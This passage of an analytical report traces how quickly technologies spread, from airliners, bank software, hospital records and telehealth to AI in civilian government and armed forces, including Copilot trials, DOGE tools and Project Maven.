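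Certification was therefore a fairly small part of the delay for airliners. The larger part was the time it took for airlines to replace their old aircraft. Suppose a country has 3,000 airliners of evenly spread ages, each of which lasts 30 years, and airlines replace them only when they wear out. They retire 100 a year. If every replacement is of the new type, its share of the fleet after t years is:

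share(t) = t / 30

The share of aircraft with the new technology reaches 10% after three years, one third after ten and 90% after 27. The spread time, from 10% to 90%, is therefore 24 years, even though every buyer chooses the new technology from the first day. Adoption rises in a straight line, without a slow start, because the rate depends on when old aircraft wear out.

A new type of aircraft spreads faster when the fleet is growing. If the fleet grows steadily by 3.5% a year and every buyer chooses the new type, its share reaches about 45% after ten years. If the fleet does not grow and only half of buyers choose it, the share is one sixth. The second case is closer to what happened in the market for small airliners. Boeing kept selling its 737, a design from the 1960s, and the version that entered service in 2017 still had mostly conventional flight controls. An update to an approved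 design is cheaper to certify than a new aircraft, and pilots need little retraining. Strict certification of new designs can therefore add to the delay caused by long equipment life, because it gives manufacturers a reason to keep updating old designs.

The arithmetic applies only to technology that is part of the airframe. Airlines can fit a separate electronic box to an old aircraft during maintenance. At the end of 1987, Congress required collision-avoidance systems on large airliners, and airlines had fitted them by the end of 1993. Airlines do not convert old aircraft to fly-by-wire because that would mean rebuilding and recertifying the whole control system.

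### Old core systems: banks

Banks were among the first companies to automate their main work. By 1950 the Bank of America was opening about 23,000 current accounts a month, and its branches closed at 2 p.m. so that bookkeepers could enter the day's cheques by hand. It asked the Stanford Research Institute in California to design a machine for the job. General Electric delivered the first production model in 1959, and the bank had 32 of them within a few years. American banks agreed to print account numbers on cheques in magnetic ink so that machines could read them. They agreed far sooner than the railroads did on positive train control (PTC), partly because every bank was struggling with too much paperwork and the change was cheap.

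A bank's core system is the program that keeps balances and records each transaction. Many large banks wrote theirs between the 1960s and the 1980s, often in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. They later connected cash machines, card payments, telephone banking and websites to it. Each addition was cheaper than a new core system but made the old one harder to remove, because a replacement would have to work with every connected service from its first day. Reuters estimated in 2017 that 43% of banking systems were built on COBOL, though the figure is rough because banks rarely publish such details.

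In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about 5 million customers in one weekend from systems it rented from its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform did not work properly. Up to 1.9 million people could not get into their accounts online, some customers could see other people's details, and service did not return to normal until December. The failure cost TSB about £330 million that year, and regulators later fined it almost £49 million. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia had a better result when it replaced its core system in stages between 2008 and 2013, but the work cost more than A$1 billion, nearly twice the first estimate.

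Many banks became as dependent on old software as the IRS, even though they have strong competitors and don't need to ask a legislature for money. A bank saves money every year that it puts off a replacement, and the managers who approve one take the blame if it fails. New banks have no old software to replace, and several that opened in Britain in the 2010s started with modern systems, much as a firm building a new factory in 1920 could choose electric motors without scrapping a steam engine.

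### Paying hospitals to keep electronic records

Hospitals used computers for billing from the 1960s, but in 2008 only 9.4% of general hospitals in the United States had even a basic electronic record, with patients' diagnoses, drugs, test results and doctors' notes. Hospitals had to pay for these systems, while much of the benefit went to others. For instance, if a doctor can see last week's scan and doesn't order another, the insurer saves money and the hospital may lose a fee.

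Under the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of February 2009, the government paid hospitals from 2011 if they used approved systems for specified tasks, such as ordering drugs, and from 2015 it cut payments to those that didn't. According to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, general hospitals received about $21 billion, which works out at roughly $5 million each.

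The table compares the federal figures for adoption to a logistic curve that continues the trend of 2008–2010, before the payments began.

| Year | Hospitals with at least a basic record | Curve from the 2008–2010 trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 9% |
| 2010 | 16% | 16% |
| 2012 | 44% | 25% |
| 2014 | 76% | 37% |
| 2015 | 84% | 44% |

A single curve fitted to these figures from 2008 to 2015 gives a spread time of about eight years, compared with about 25 for electronic tax filing and 30 for factory motors.

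The health researcher Julia Adler-Milstein and a colleague tested how much of this was due to the law. They compared 4,268 hospitals that could receive the payments with 851 that could not, mainly psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals. In the eligible group, the share with electronic records had risen by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and then rose by 14.2, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). In the ineligible group the annual rise went from 0.1 points to 3.3. The difference between the two changes is:

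(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 points a year

The study therefore attributes about 8 points a year to the law. But the ineligible hospitals started near zero, where an S-curve is almost flat, so they might have lagged even without the law. The curve in the table allows for this and gives a similar answer, since the 40-point gap in 2015 equals 8 points a year for five years. Both estimates could be too low, because hospitals may have started buying in 2009 in anticipation of the payments, and because ineligible hospitals could use the better software and trained staff that the programme had created.

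Many doctors were unhappy with electronic records. In 2015, Christine Sinsky, a physician, and her colleagues watched 57 American doctors at work for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27% of their office day with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work. In a later survey, Edward Melnick and colleagues asked 870 doctors to rate their record system on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 46, compared with 68 for a typical product. Doctors who gave lower scores were also more likely to report burnout, though burnout may itself have led them to rate the systems more harshly.

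The software was only partly to blame. American doctors also had to write long notes to justify their bills and meet reporting rules. Lance Downing and colleagues reported in 2018 that American notes were nearly four times as long as notes written in other countries with the same company's software. The HITECH payments may have made things worse by rewarding hospitals for buying systems quickly and completing a list of tasks, whether or not the systems suited the staff. The payments also did little at first to make hospitals share records. In 2015 only about a quarter of hospitals could find, send, receive and use patient information from other organisations electronically.

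Adler-Milstein acknowledged that the programme "may not feel like money well spent right now" but predicted that it would within a decade, according to Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records* (2017). The money clearly sped up adoption. It did much less to shorten the wait for benefits, because hospitals still had to redesign their work around the new records, as factory owners had done around electric motors.

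### Telehealth in 2020

Doctors had been able to see patients by video for decades, but this was rare because of the rules of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The traditional programme generally paid only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic or hospital for the call. It covered about 100 services, and 0.3% of its members used any of them in 2016, according to KFF's *Medicare and Telehealth*. Doctors usually also needed a licence in the patient's state.

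In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the US government suspended limits on where Medicare patients could be when they used telehealth, raised payments, covered more services and let doctors treat Medicare patients in other states. Telehealth rose from 0.1% of primary care visits in traditional Medicare in February to nearly 44% in April, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS reports Medicare primary care telehealth use during pandemic* (2020). Telehealth visits reached about 1.3 million a week. Published figures for the earlier weekly total range from 2,000 to 14,000, so the increase was at least ninetyfold.

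The pandemic and the new rules arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Many patients were afraid to visit a clinic, and telehealth's share of visits looked larger because in-person visits had collapsed. But fear of infection does not fully explain the pattern. ASPE (2020), the federal health department's policy office, found that the share in April ranged from one-third in Phoenix to nearly two-thirds in Boston, and that use was also high in San Francisco, which had largely escaped the first wave. The Health Care Cost Institute's *Telehealth use increased more than 50 fold for primary care visits* found higher use in states with more generous telehealth policies. The new rules were probably necessary for such a fast change, and the pandemic gave doctors and patients a reason to use them immediately.

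Telehealth could spread in weeks because it needed little new investment. Most doctors and patients already had telephones, and many had cameras and an internet connection. A doctor could start by phoning a patient, whereas a hospital installing electronic records had to choose a supplier, move its data and retrain its staff.

Much of the increase did not last. Telehealth's share of Medicare primary care visits fell to about 30% in May 2020 as patients began returning to clinics, according to Open Minds' *Nearly Half Of Medicare Primary Care Visits Were Provided Using Telehealth*. Across all types of care, about 47% of patients in traditional Medicare used telehealth in the second quarter of 2020, but only about 13% did in the last quarter of 2023, even though most of the suspended rules had not come back into force. Telehealth use lasted best in care that depends least on physical examinations.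 In the spring and summer of 2021, it still accounted for over a third of US outpatient visits for mental health and addiction, but only about 5% of other outpatient visits.

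## AI in civilian government, 2017–2026

AI chatbots reached government offices about as easily as telehealth reached doctors, because anyone with a web browser can use one. Some civil servants were using them within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by late 2025 American public employees were about as likely as private-sector employees to use AI at work. But few agencies had redesigned a service around AI, and there was little evidence that AI had made services faster or better for the public.

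Governments had used narrower kinds of AI for much longer. The US Postal Service's sorting machines have read handwritten addresses since the 1990s. In 2020 the American legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues published *Government by Algorithm*, one of the first systematic counts of federal agencies using machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Of 142 agencies, 64 had at least experimented with it. The team found 157 uses and rated only 12% of them as highly sophisticated.

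### Applications reported by US agencies

Since a 2020 executive order, most federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI use cases. Twenty-one agencies listed 710 use cases in 2023. Forty-one agencies listed more than 3,600 in 2025, up 69% from the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of these tools help decide benefit claims or support police investigations, but many do back-office work.

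Large agencies, with more than 15,000 staff, reported 76% of federal AI use cases in 2025. They averaged 211 each, while small agencies averaged five. The gap is growing. The large agencies' total rose by about 85% in a year, while other agencies' total rose by about 30%. Nearly 60% of the use cases with a known stage were still in pilot or pre-deployment. If the same share applies to those whose stage is unknown, federal agencies had about 1,500 AI applications in operation.

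These figures are rough, because agencies fill in the inventories themselves and disagree about what counts. Some listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally several times. The inventories also omit AI used by the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies, which are exempt, and AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed. Each entry counts equally, whether three analysts tried the tool once or it screens millions of travellers. Clearer instructions from the White House budget office probably account for some of the growth. Many entries also lack a permanent identification number, so researchers can't follow most projects from one year to the next.

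The inventories are weakest on risk. An agency has to label a use "high-impact" if AI output is a principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. It must then describe its testing, monitoring and appeals process, among other things. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact applications already in use lacked some of this information, so outsiders can't check whether all the safeguards were in place. The gaps don't prove that safeguards were missing, because an agency that listed one measure as "in process" counted as incomplete. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one of them labeled it high-impact.

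### Employees who use AI

Surveys of employees avoid the problem of defining an application. Gallup asks Americans how often they use AI in their jobs, and Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* compares public and private employees. The table adds the 2023 figure for frequent use in the public sector, from Smart Cities Dive, and Gallup's 2023 averages for all employees. "Frequent" means at least a few times a week.

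| Share of employees using AI | Public sector, 2023 | All employees, 2023 | Public sector, late 2025 | Private sector, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 17% | 21% | 43% | 41% |
| Frequently | 10% | 11% | 21% | 25% |

Public employees have caught up in whether they use AI at all, but apparently not in how often they use it. In 2023 the share who used it at all was about four percentage points below the average, and by late 2025 it was two points above the share of private employees. The share who used it frequently was one point below the average in 2023 and four points below that of private employees in late 2025. Differences this small could partly be sampling error, and the 2023 average includes public employees. Still, the pattern matches the one Comin and Mestieri found between countries, where late adopters caught up in whether they used a technology but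 not in how much.

Makridis notes that government has more office jobs than the private sector, which favours government in this comparison. In finance, where most people work at desks, 40% of employees used AI frequently. American civil servants therefore probably use AI much less often than private employees who do similar work.

Even so, AI is spreading among public employees much faster than most earlier office technology did. A logistic curve fitted to the public-sector figures for 2023 and 2025 gives a spread time of about eight years if all employees eventually use AI, and about six if only 60% do. Electronic tax filing took about 25 years. The estimate depends on two survey results and a guess at the share of employees who will eventually use AI, but no plausible share gives a spread time near 25 years.

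Managers seem to strongly influence how much employees use AI. In public bodies that had adopted AI, 65% of employees whose managers actively supported it used it frequently, compared with 37% of those with little support. Supportive managers may work in offices where AI is more useful, so their support probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Only 37% of public-sector employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector.

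InnovateUS, which trains American public servants, surveyed people before its courses and received more than 106,000 responses. Of the respondents, 51% had never used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, and 19% of those non-users did not know whether their employer allowed it (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). People who sign up for an introductory course are not a fair sample of the workforce, but the finding about permission is still useful because an agency can fix that problem with a one-page policy. InnovateUS has not yet established whether its training changes everyday work, according to Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*.

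### Time saved in trials

Britain has published results from some of the most detailed trials of AI in government offices. In late 2024 and early 2025, three of these trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs.

The largest trial gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations for three months. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. That figure comes from a survey in which people chose a range of minutes. The evaluators took the middle of each range, counted the top one, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes, and had no comparison group. Only 7,115 people answered, and those who liked Copilot may well have been more likely to reply. The average would have been about 9 minutes if everyone else had saved nothing,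 but that assumption is too pessimistic because about 80% of licence holders used Copilot in any given month.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has a better design. The department, which runs Britain's welfare system, surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, then adjusted for differences such as grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. But staff had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, nobody had measured their work before the trial, and every figure was still based on staff's own estimates. The trial also left out jobcentres and other frontline offices, where most of the public deals with the department.

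The trade ministry tried to count the extra work that Copilot created. It asked staff to record in a diary how long each task took and how long it would have taken without AI. If someone never used the result, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the evaluators counted the time spent as a negative saving. This adjustment halved the average saving on research summaries, from 1.6 hours to 0.8, and made scheduling a net loss. It may be too harsh, because some of the new tasks were presumably worth doing.

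The ministry also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) gives the results, with accuracy scored from 1 to 5:

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
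| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The test had so few participants that one slow worker could change the result in any row. AI models have also improved greatly since 2024, so the poor spreadsheet results are a bad guide to current tools. The method is still useful because it found a problem that the diaries had missed: staff reported saving time on data analysis, but the Copilot users in the test were slower and less accurate than the others.

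American estimates are less careful. A State Department official told a conference in October 2026 that the department's chatbot saved people about two hours a week, which is close to the British figures. Pennsylvania reported that its employees saved an average of 95 minutes when they used ChatGPT for drafting and summarising, according to McCue (2026), in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use*. The state had trained 175 people for the purpose. Its average covers only the occasions when people chose to use the tool, so it will be higher than an average over all working days.

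None of these trials showed that a public service improved. At the trade ministry, some Copilot users spent the time they saved on policy work, and others took a walk at lunchtime. Their colleagues noticed no difference, and the ministry found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it had not set out to measure this.

Time savings for staff may not reach the public. Suppose a disability claim needs three hours of staff time but takes 60 days, mostly because the office is waiting for a medical report. If AI saves an hour of writing, the claimant still waits about 60 days. To shorten the wait, the agency has to change the process, for instance by having software request the report on the day the claim arrives. An assistant that drafts emails fits into the old routine as easily as typists did in the British Civil Service. The pattern is similar in business, where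 Gallup found in February 2026 only limited evidence that AI had fundamentally changed how American organisations worked.

### Abandoned projects

Some government chatbots failed because they gave bad answers. New York City opened one in 2023 to explain local rules to business owners. The chatbot, which cost nearly $600,000, told them they could take their employees' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. Reporters exposed the errors, but the city left it online for almost two more years, until a new mayor announced its closure in early 2026.

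Long Beach, California, first tested its chatbot in a smaller pilot, which gave officials a chance to stop the project if the results were mediocre. Residents gave the chatbot middling ratings, and officials found it answered questions little better than an ordinary search bar, so they paused it, according to Government Technology.

Other AI projects could not get past the prototype stage. Britain's welfare department dropped two, including Aigent, which was meant to speed up disability payments. Tech Monitor reports that officials described "frustrations and false starts" in making AI systems scalable and testing them thoroughly.

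The British government closed a third group of tools because commercial products had made them redundant. Its in-house AI team had built Redbox, a chatbot for summarising documents and preparing briefings, which more than 6,000 civil servants used. The team retired the code in December 2025, by which time Copilot and similar products could do the same work. In May 2026 a minister confirmed the closure of Redbox and three other tools, and said that several had been "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms" (Global Government Forum, *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*, 2026). The trade ministry kept its own version of Redbox. According to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026), two years of changes had adapted this version to the ministry's sensitive material.

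Building Redbox may have been reasonable, because few commercial products were ready for government documents when the team started, and the work taught officials what to ask of suppliers. But Redbox lasted about two years, which shows how short the useful life of government AI software can be. By comparison, the IRS was able to use a tax program it wrote in the 1960s for sixty years.

### Britain, Estonia and the OECD survey

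Britain has moved from many small projects towards a few large ones. When the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023, 37% had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes. The prime minister's office later backed showcase projects called the AI Exemplars. Probation officers, for example, have used AI to summarise more than 150,000 meetings. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that departments could run pilots well, but expanding them was slow and expensive. Teams struggled with unsuitable data and purchasing rules, and departments often unknowingly duplicated each other's work.

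The government is also testing AI with the public. GOV.UK Chat searches the government's website and uses a language model to write an answer from the pages it finds. After tests, officials began opening it to more people in 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

Estonia, with 1.3 million people, adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and aimed for at least 50 government uses of AI by the end of 2020. Later official counts passed 100. These counts have the same faults as the American inventories, but one early project did change how a service worked. Farmers who receive certain subsidies must mow their grassland, and inspectors used to visit only about one farm in twenty. Since 2018 the farm payments agency has used machine learning to detect mowing in satellite images. The agency can now check every field, warn farmers before the deadline, and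 focus inspections on doubtful cases.

Estonia could move quickly because it had already made many of the investments that AI tools depend on. Its agencies have exchanged data through a common system since 2001, and nearly everyone has a digital identity. A new AI tool can therefore draw on records that in Britain or the United States might be split across several incompatible databases. Estonia's small size also helps. Bürokratt, a more ambitious plan for a single assistant covering all state services, has progressed more slowly. Its first versions mainly answered questions on individual agencies' websites.

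The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, asked governments about AI for its 2023 index of digital government. About 70% of the 33 member countries surveyed said they had used AI to improve internal operations and about two-thirds to improve services, but far fewer had used it to make policy. A country could answer yes if one ministry had one project, so the survey measures only first use. In 2025 the OECD examined 200 examples and found many still at the pilot stage, held back by missing skills, old systems and poor data. Britain and the United States are therefore fairly typical.

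### Why AI is hard for governments to buy

Federal purchases of AI face all the usual procurement delays, and several of these are worse because AI changes quickly. Agencies plan their budgets 18 months ahead, so an official drafting a request in April 2022 was asking for money to spend from October 2023. ChatGPT was released between those dates, so the request could not have mentioned it.

Central purchasing has removed some of this delay for simple chatbots. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer federal agencies their products for $1 for the first year, so agencies could start at once, without a new appropriation. But an agency that comes to depend on these products may have little bargaining power when the price rises, as the Census Office found with Hollerith's tabulators.

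Models also change during a pilot. Suppose an agency tests a model on 500 old cases and finds errors in 2%. If the supplier replaces the model three months later, the agency no longer knows the error rate. It can rerun the 500 cases in an afternoon if it kept them and knows the right answers. Federal rules are suited to slower change. A federal security authorisation is based on an assessment at one point in time, and a major change can trigger another assessment. According to Brookings, an agency may also wait six to nine months for permission to survey the public about a new tool.

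Evaluations also arrive late. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) appeared 18 months after the trial ended. By then the original Redbox no longer existed, and the department had become part of a larger one in July 2026. The welfare department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, nine months before it published its study of the paid version. Officials who wait for a thorough evaluation may end up reading about software that is no longer in use.

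Few officials have the expertise to judge these systems. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal advertisements for technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3% mentioned AI. The share reached about 8% in 2024, after President Biden ordered a hiring campaign. Contractors supply much of the missing expertise. Where agencies disclosed who developed an application, contractors had worked on 72% of those deployed and about half of those still in development. Agencies may be learning to build more themselves, or they may be able to make prototypes but need suppliers to make them reliable.

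### The Department of Government Efficiency

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in early 2025, with Elon Musk as its most prominent figure, to cut spending and modernise federal technology. Unusually, this powerful office wanted to use AI immediately and had little patience for the normal reviews.

Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer, wrote a program to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the program sent a language model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or a few pages. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts as unnecessary. It also estimated that over a thousand were worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said that staff reviewed the decisions before it cancelled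 anything, and Lavingia said that nobody should simply follow the program's output.

DOGE also built a tool to find regulations that the law did not require. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the housing department had used it on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks, a job that would have taken lawyers months. A department employee said the tool had misread the law in several places.

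These projects show that a federal agency can deploy AI in weeks when its leaders insist, but not that the normal reviews were unnecessary. A test on a few dozen contracts would have revealed the $34 million error in a day or two.

The same campaign removed many of the people who could have done such tests. About 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025 and the government hired about 68,000, according to the Office of Personnel Management. The cuts closed 18F, a team of technologists who helped agencies build and buy software. Many of the AI specialists from Biden's hiring drive were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss, though nobody has published how many left. From January 2025 to March 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, about half the number for 2024 alone.

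Brookings suggests that DOGE may also have made employees less willing to try AI tools that could save them time, because it linked AI so openly to job cuts. By November 2025 the head of the Office of Personnel Management was saying that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, but agencies' workforces remained smaller.

### Human review after the cuts

Most government policies on AI promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks the output before it has any effect. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Agriculture Department, called human review "untenable" and said "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

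Rojas set conditions. He said AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, should have as few permissions as possible, and the agency should monitor them continuously on a well-protected network. He also called for regulation of the companies that make agents. He was not announcing a policy for the whole department, and Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed with him at the same event and defended human review.

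If AI drafts 100,000 letters a month and each takes five minutes to check, an agency needs about 60 full-time reviewers to check them all. It could instead check a random sample of 400 in 33 hours. If 2% of letters contain a serious error, the agency could estimate that rate from the sample to within about 1.4 percentage points, enough to notice if the system gets much worse. But about 2,000 letters a month would contain a serious error, and reviewers would catch only about eight of them. Sampling is therefore reasonable for internal summaries but a poor safeguard for decisions about someone's income.

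Australia's welfare agency used to have staff investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year between people's benefits and their tax records. In 2015 it began automating most of this work in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which at times issued 20,000 notices a week. The program used no machine learning. It spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, which a caseworker would have recognised as wrong. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout, and so to owe money. The government raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before it ended the scheme.

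American hiring rules now depend on the kind of review that Rojas says his agency lacks the resources for. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told "overly cautious" agencies that most uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are not high-impact and so don't need the tests and monitoring required for high-impact uses. It reasoned that an official independently reviews the evidence and makes the decision, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that an AI recommendation can largely determine who gets a job even if a person approves the choice. The objection is stronger in an agency that has lost staff. An official with 300 applications to review in one afternoon will probably accept the software's ranking, and the agency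 will have skipped the tests that might have shown whether that ranking was reliable.

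## New technology in armed forces, from steam warships to AI

Armed forces have a stronger reason than a welfare agency to adopt new technology quickly, because an enemy may adopt it first. This competition has often made them buy new machines early, and war has made them use those machines far more. But competition has done less to shorten the time they need to retrain, reorganise and build up suppliers.

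### From sail to steam, 1821–1873

The Royal Navy acquired its first steam vessels in 1821 and 1822, about 15 years after Fulton began his steamboat service on the Hudson, and used them mainly as tugs. It had good reasons to keep steam out of its main warships. Paddle wheels took up space needed for guns, and a single cannonball could disable them. Early engines also burned so much coal that a warship could not stay at sea for long without sails.

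The screw propeller, which sits underwater at the stern, avoided the drawbacks of paddles. In 1845 the Admiralty tied the screw ship *Rattler* to the paddle ship *Alecto*, stern to stern, and *Rattler* towed *Alecto* backwards. France launched a fast screw battleship, *Napoléon*, in 1850, and Britain launched one in 1852. Over the next decade the two navies built or converted dozens more.

Rivalry between Britain and France led both navies to install steam engines quickly, but neither could give up sails until engines used less coal and ships could refuel around the world. Britain's first ocean-going battleship without sails, *Devastation*, entered service in 1873, more than 50 years after the navy's first steamers.

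### Cost and organisation

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. The book predicts that expensive weapons that fit existing routines will spread among rich states, that cheap methods that disrupt those routines will spread among flexible organisations, and that few states will manage innovations that are both expensive and disruptive.

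Aircraft carriers fit the theory well. Britain completed the first flat-decked carrier in 1918, and the United States and Japan had theirs by 1922. A carrier's pilots, deck crews and escort ships had to train together. Officers who had built their careers on battleships also had to share power with aviators. In 1926 Congress required that aviators command American carriers, which gave pilots a route to promotion. Carrier aircraft decided the Battle of Midway in 1942, 20 years after the US Navy commissioned its first carrier.

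According to Al Jundi's review of the book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Soviet Union had money and experienced naval experts but never built a carrier to match the American ones, partly for organisational reasons. The Soviet navy also needed carriers less, because much of its fleet existed to protect the coast and missile submarines.

Russia before the First World War is harder for Horowitz to explain, because a theory about a military's money and organisation can easily miss a weakness in the industry that supplies it. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) finds that Russia stayed fairly close to Britain in submarines but fell far behind in electrical communications, though the same treasury funded both. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It sponsored research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, which weakens the reply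 Horowitz could make that electrification required more reorganisation. The main shortage was outside the armed forces. Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and too few skilled workers, and the war cut off imported parts.

### Electricity in armies and navies

Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces differently from single weapons such as submarines. A general-purpose technology improves many activities a little, and its effects come late because each use needs its own equipment, skills and procedures. Many of the effects are indirect, because the technology also makes civilian factories more productive, so they can supply more weapons. Armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them therefore gain most. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that commercial AI might instead spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries,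 though he treated this as only one possibility.

The table shows Ding and Dafoe's dates for three military uses of electricity.

| Use | First introduced | First used in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900, Britain | 1904–05 | 1914, Britain |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938, Germany |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s, Britain | First World War | 1914, half of Britain's battlefleet |

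The interval from introduction to widespread use therefore ranged from about 14 years to more than 40. Ding and Dafoe's example for armies, an electrically powered machine gun from the 1950s, is less convincing because armies had used electric telegraphs and searchlights since the nineteenth century. The US government also bought 1,300 telephone sets for military use in 1905.

The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it. Captains had held full authority over their ships once they left port, and senior officers saw radio as a threat to that authority. Part of the delay also came from a failure to understand radio's value. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and led the effort to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and presidential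 orders to complete the change.

The evidence for the indirect effect is weaker. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Electric power helped factories expand, as it helped American manufacturers in the 1920s, but so did enormous government orders.

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects could take until around the 2050s, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They acknowledge that one historical case is limited evidence and that such delays may be getting shorter. Their theory is also hard to test early on, because it allows for striking successes in a few uses. Russia, for example, jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, ten years before poor communications helped destroy one of its armies at Tannenberg.

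### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. A machine-learning model marked possible vehicles, buildings and people, and analysts checked the results. Units in the Middle East were using an early version by the end of the year. Going from launch to first use in about eight months is remarkably fast for a federal software project.

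Expanding Project Maven took much longer. Demarest's *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (2022) reports that in October 2022 an official blamed Congress for holding up the project's transfer to permanent owners. Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) reports that a five-year contract with the software company Palantir in May 2024 was meant to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five military commands. Commanders now use the system, which combines intelligence and other data, to find and select targets.

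War then sharply increased use of the Maven Smart System. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the American campaign against Iran began, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). A March memo may also explain some of the growth. In it, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make the system a program of record, with a permanent place in the budget, by the end of September. The order came almost nine years after the project began. The Marine Corps expanded its licences in October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

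Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that the Maven software had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That number alone doesn't show how much difference Maven made. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq flew more than 40,000 attack missions in 43 days without it, although missions and targets are different measures. Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) gives better evidence of reorganisation, reporting that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems.

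Stanley also said that the department was very good at tactical uses of AI but had not yet connected its logistics, procurement and supply chains. Ding and Dafoe would predict roughly this pattern of early success in one area and slow progress across the rest of the organisation.

### GenAI.mil

Most military employees encounter AI through office software. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a secure website where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. Officials have used the site to write reports to Congress, according to Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026).

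The table compares access with use. The GenAI.mil figures come from James Mazol, a senior research official, as reported in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026).

| September 2026 | People | Share of 3 million personnel |
|---|---|---|
| Can use GenAI.mil | 3 million | 100% |
| Have used GenAI.mil | 1.7 million | 57% |
| Use generative AI almost every day | About 500,000 | 17% |
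| Use the Maven Smart System | More than 100,000 | Just over 3% |

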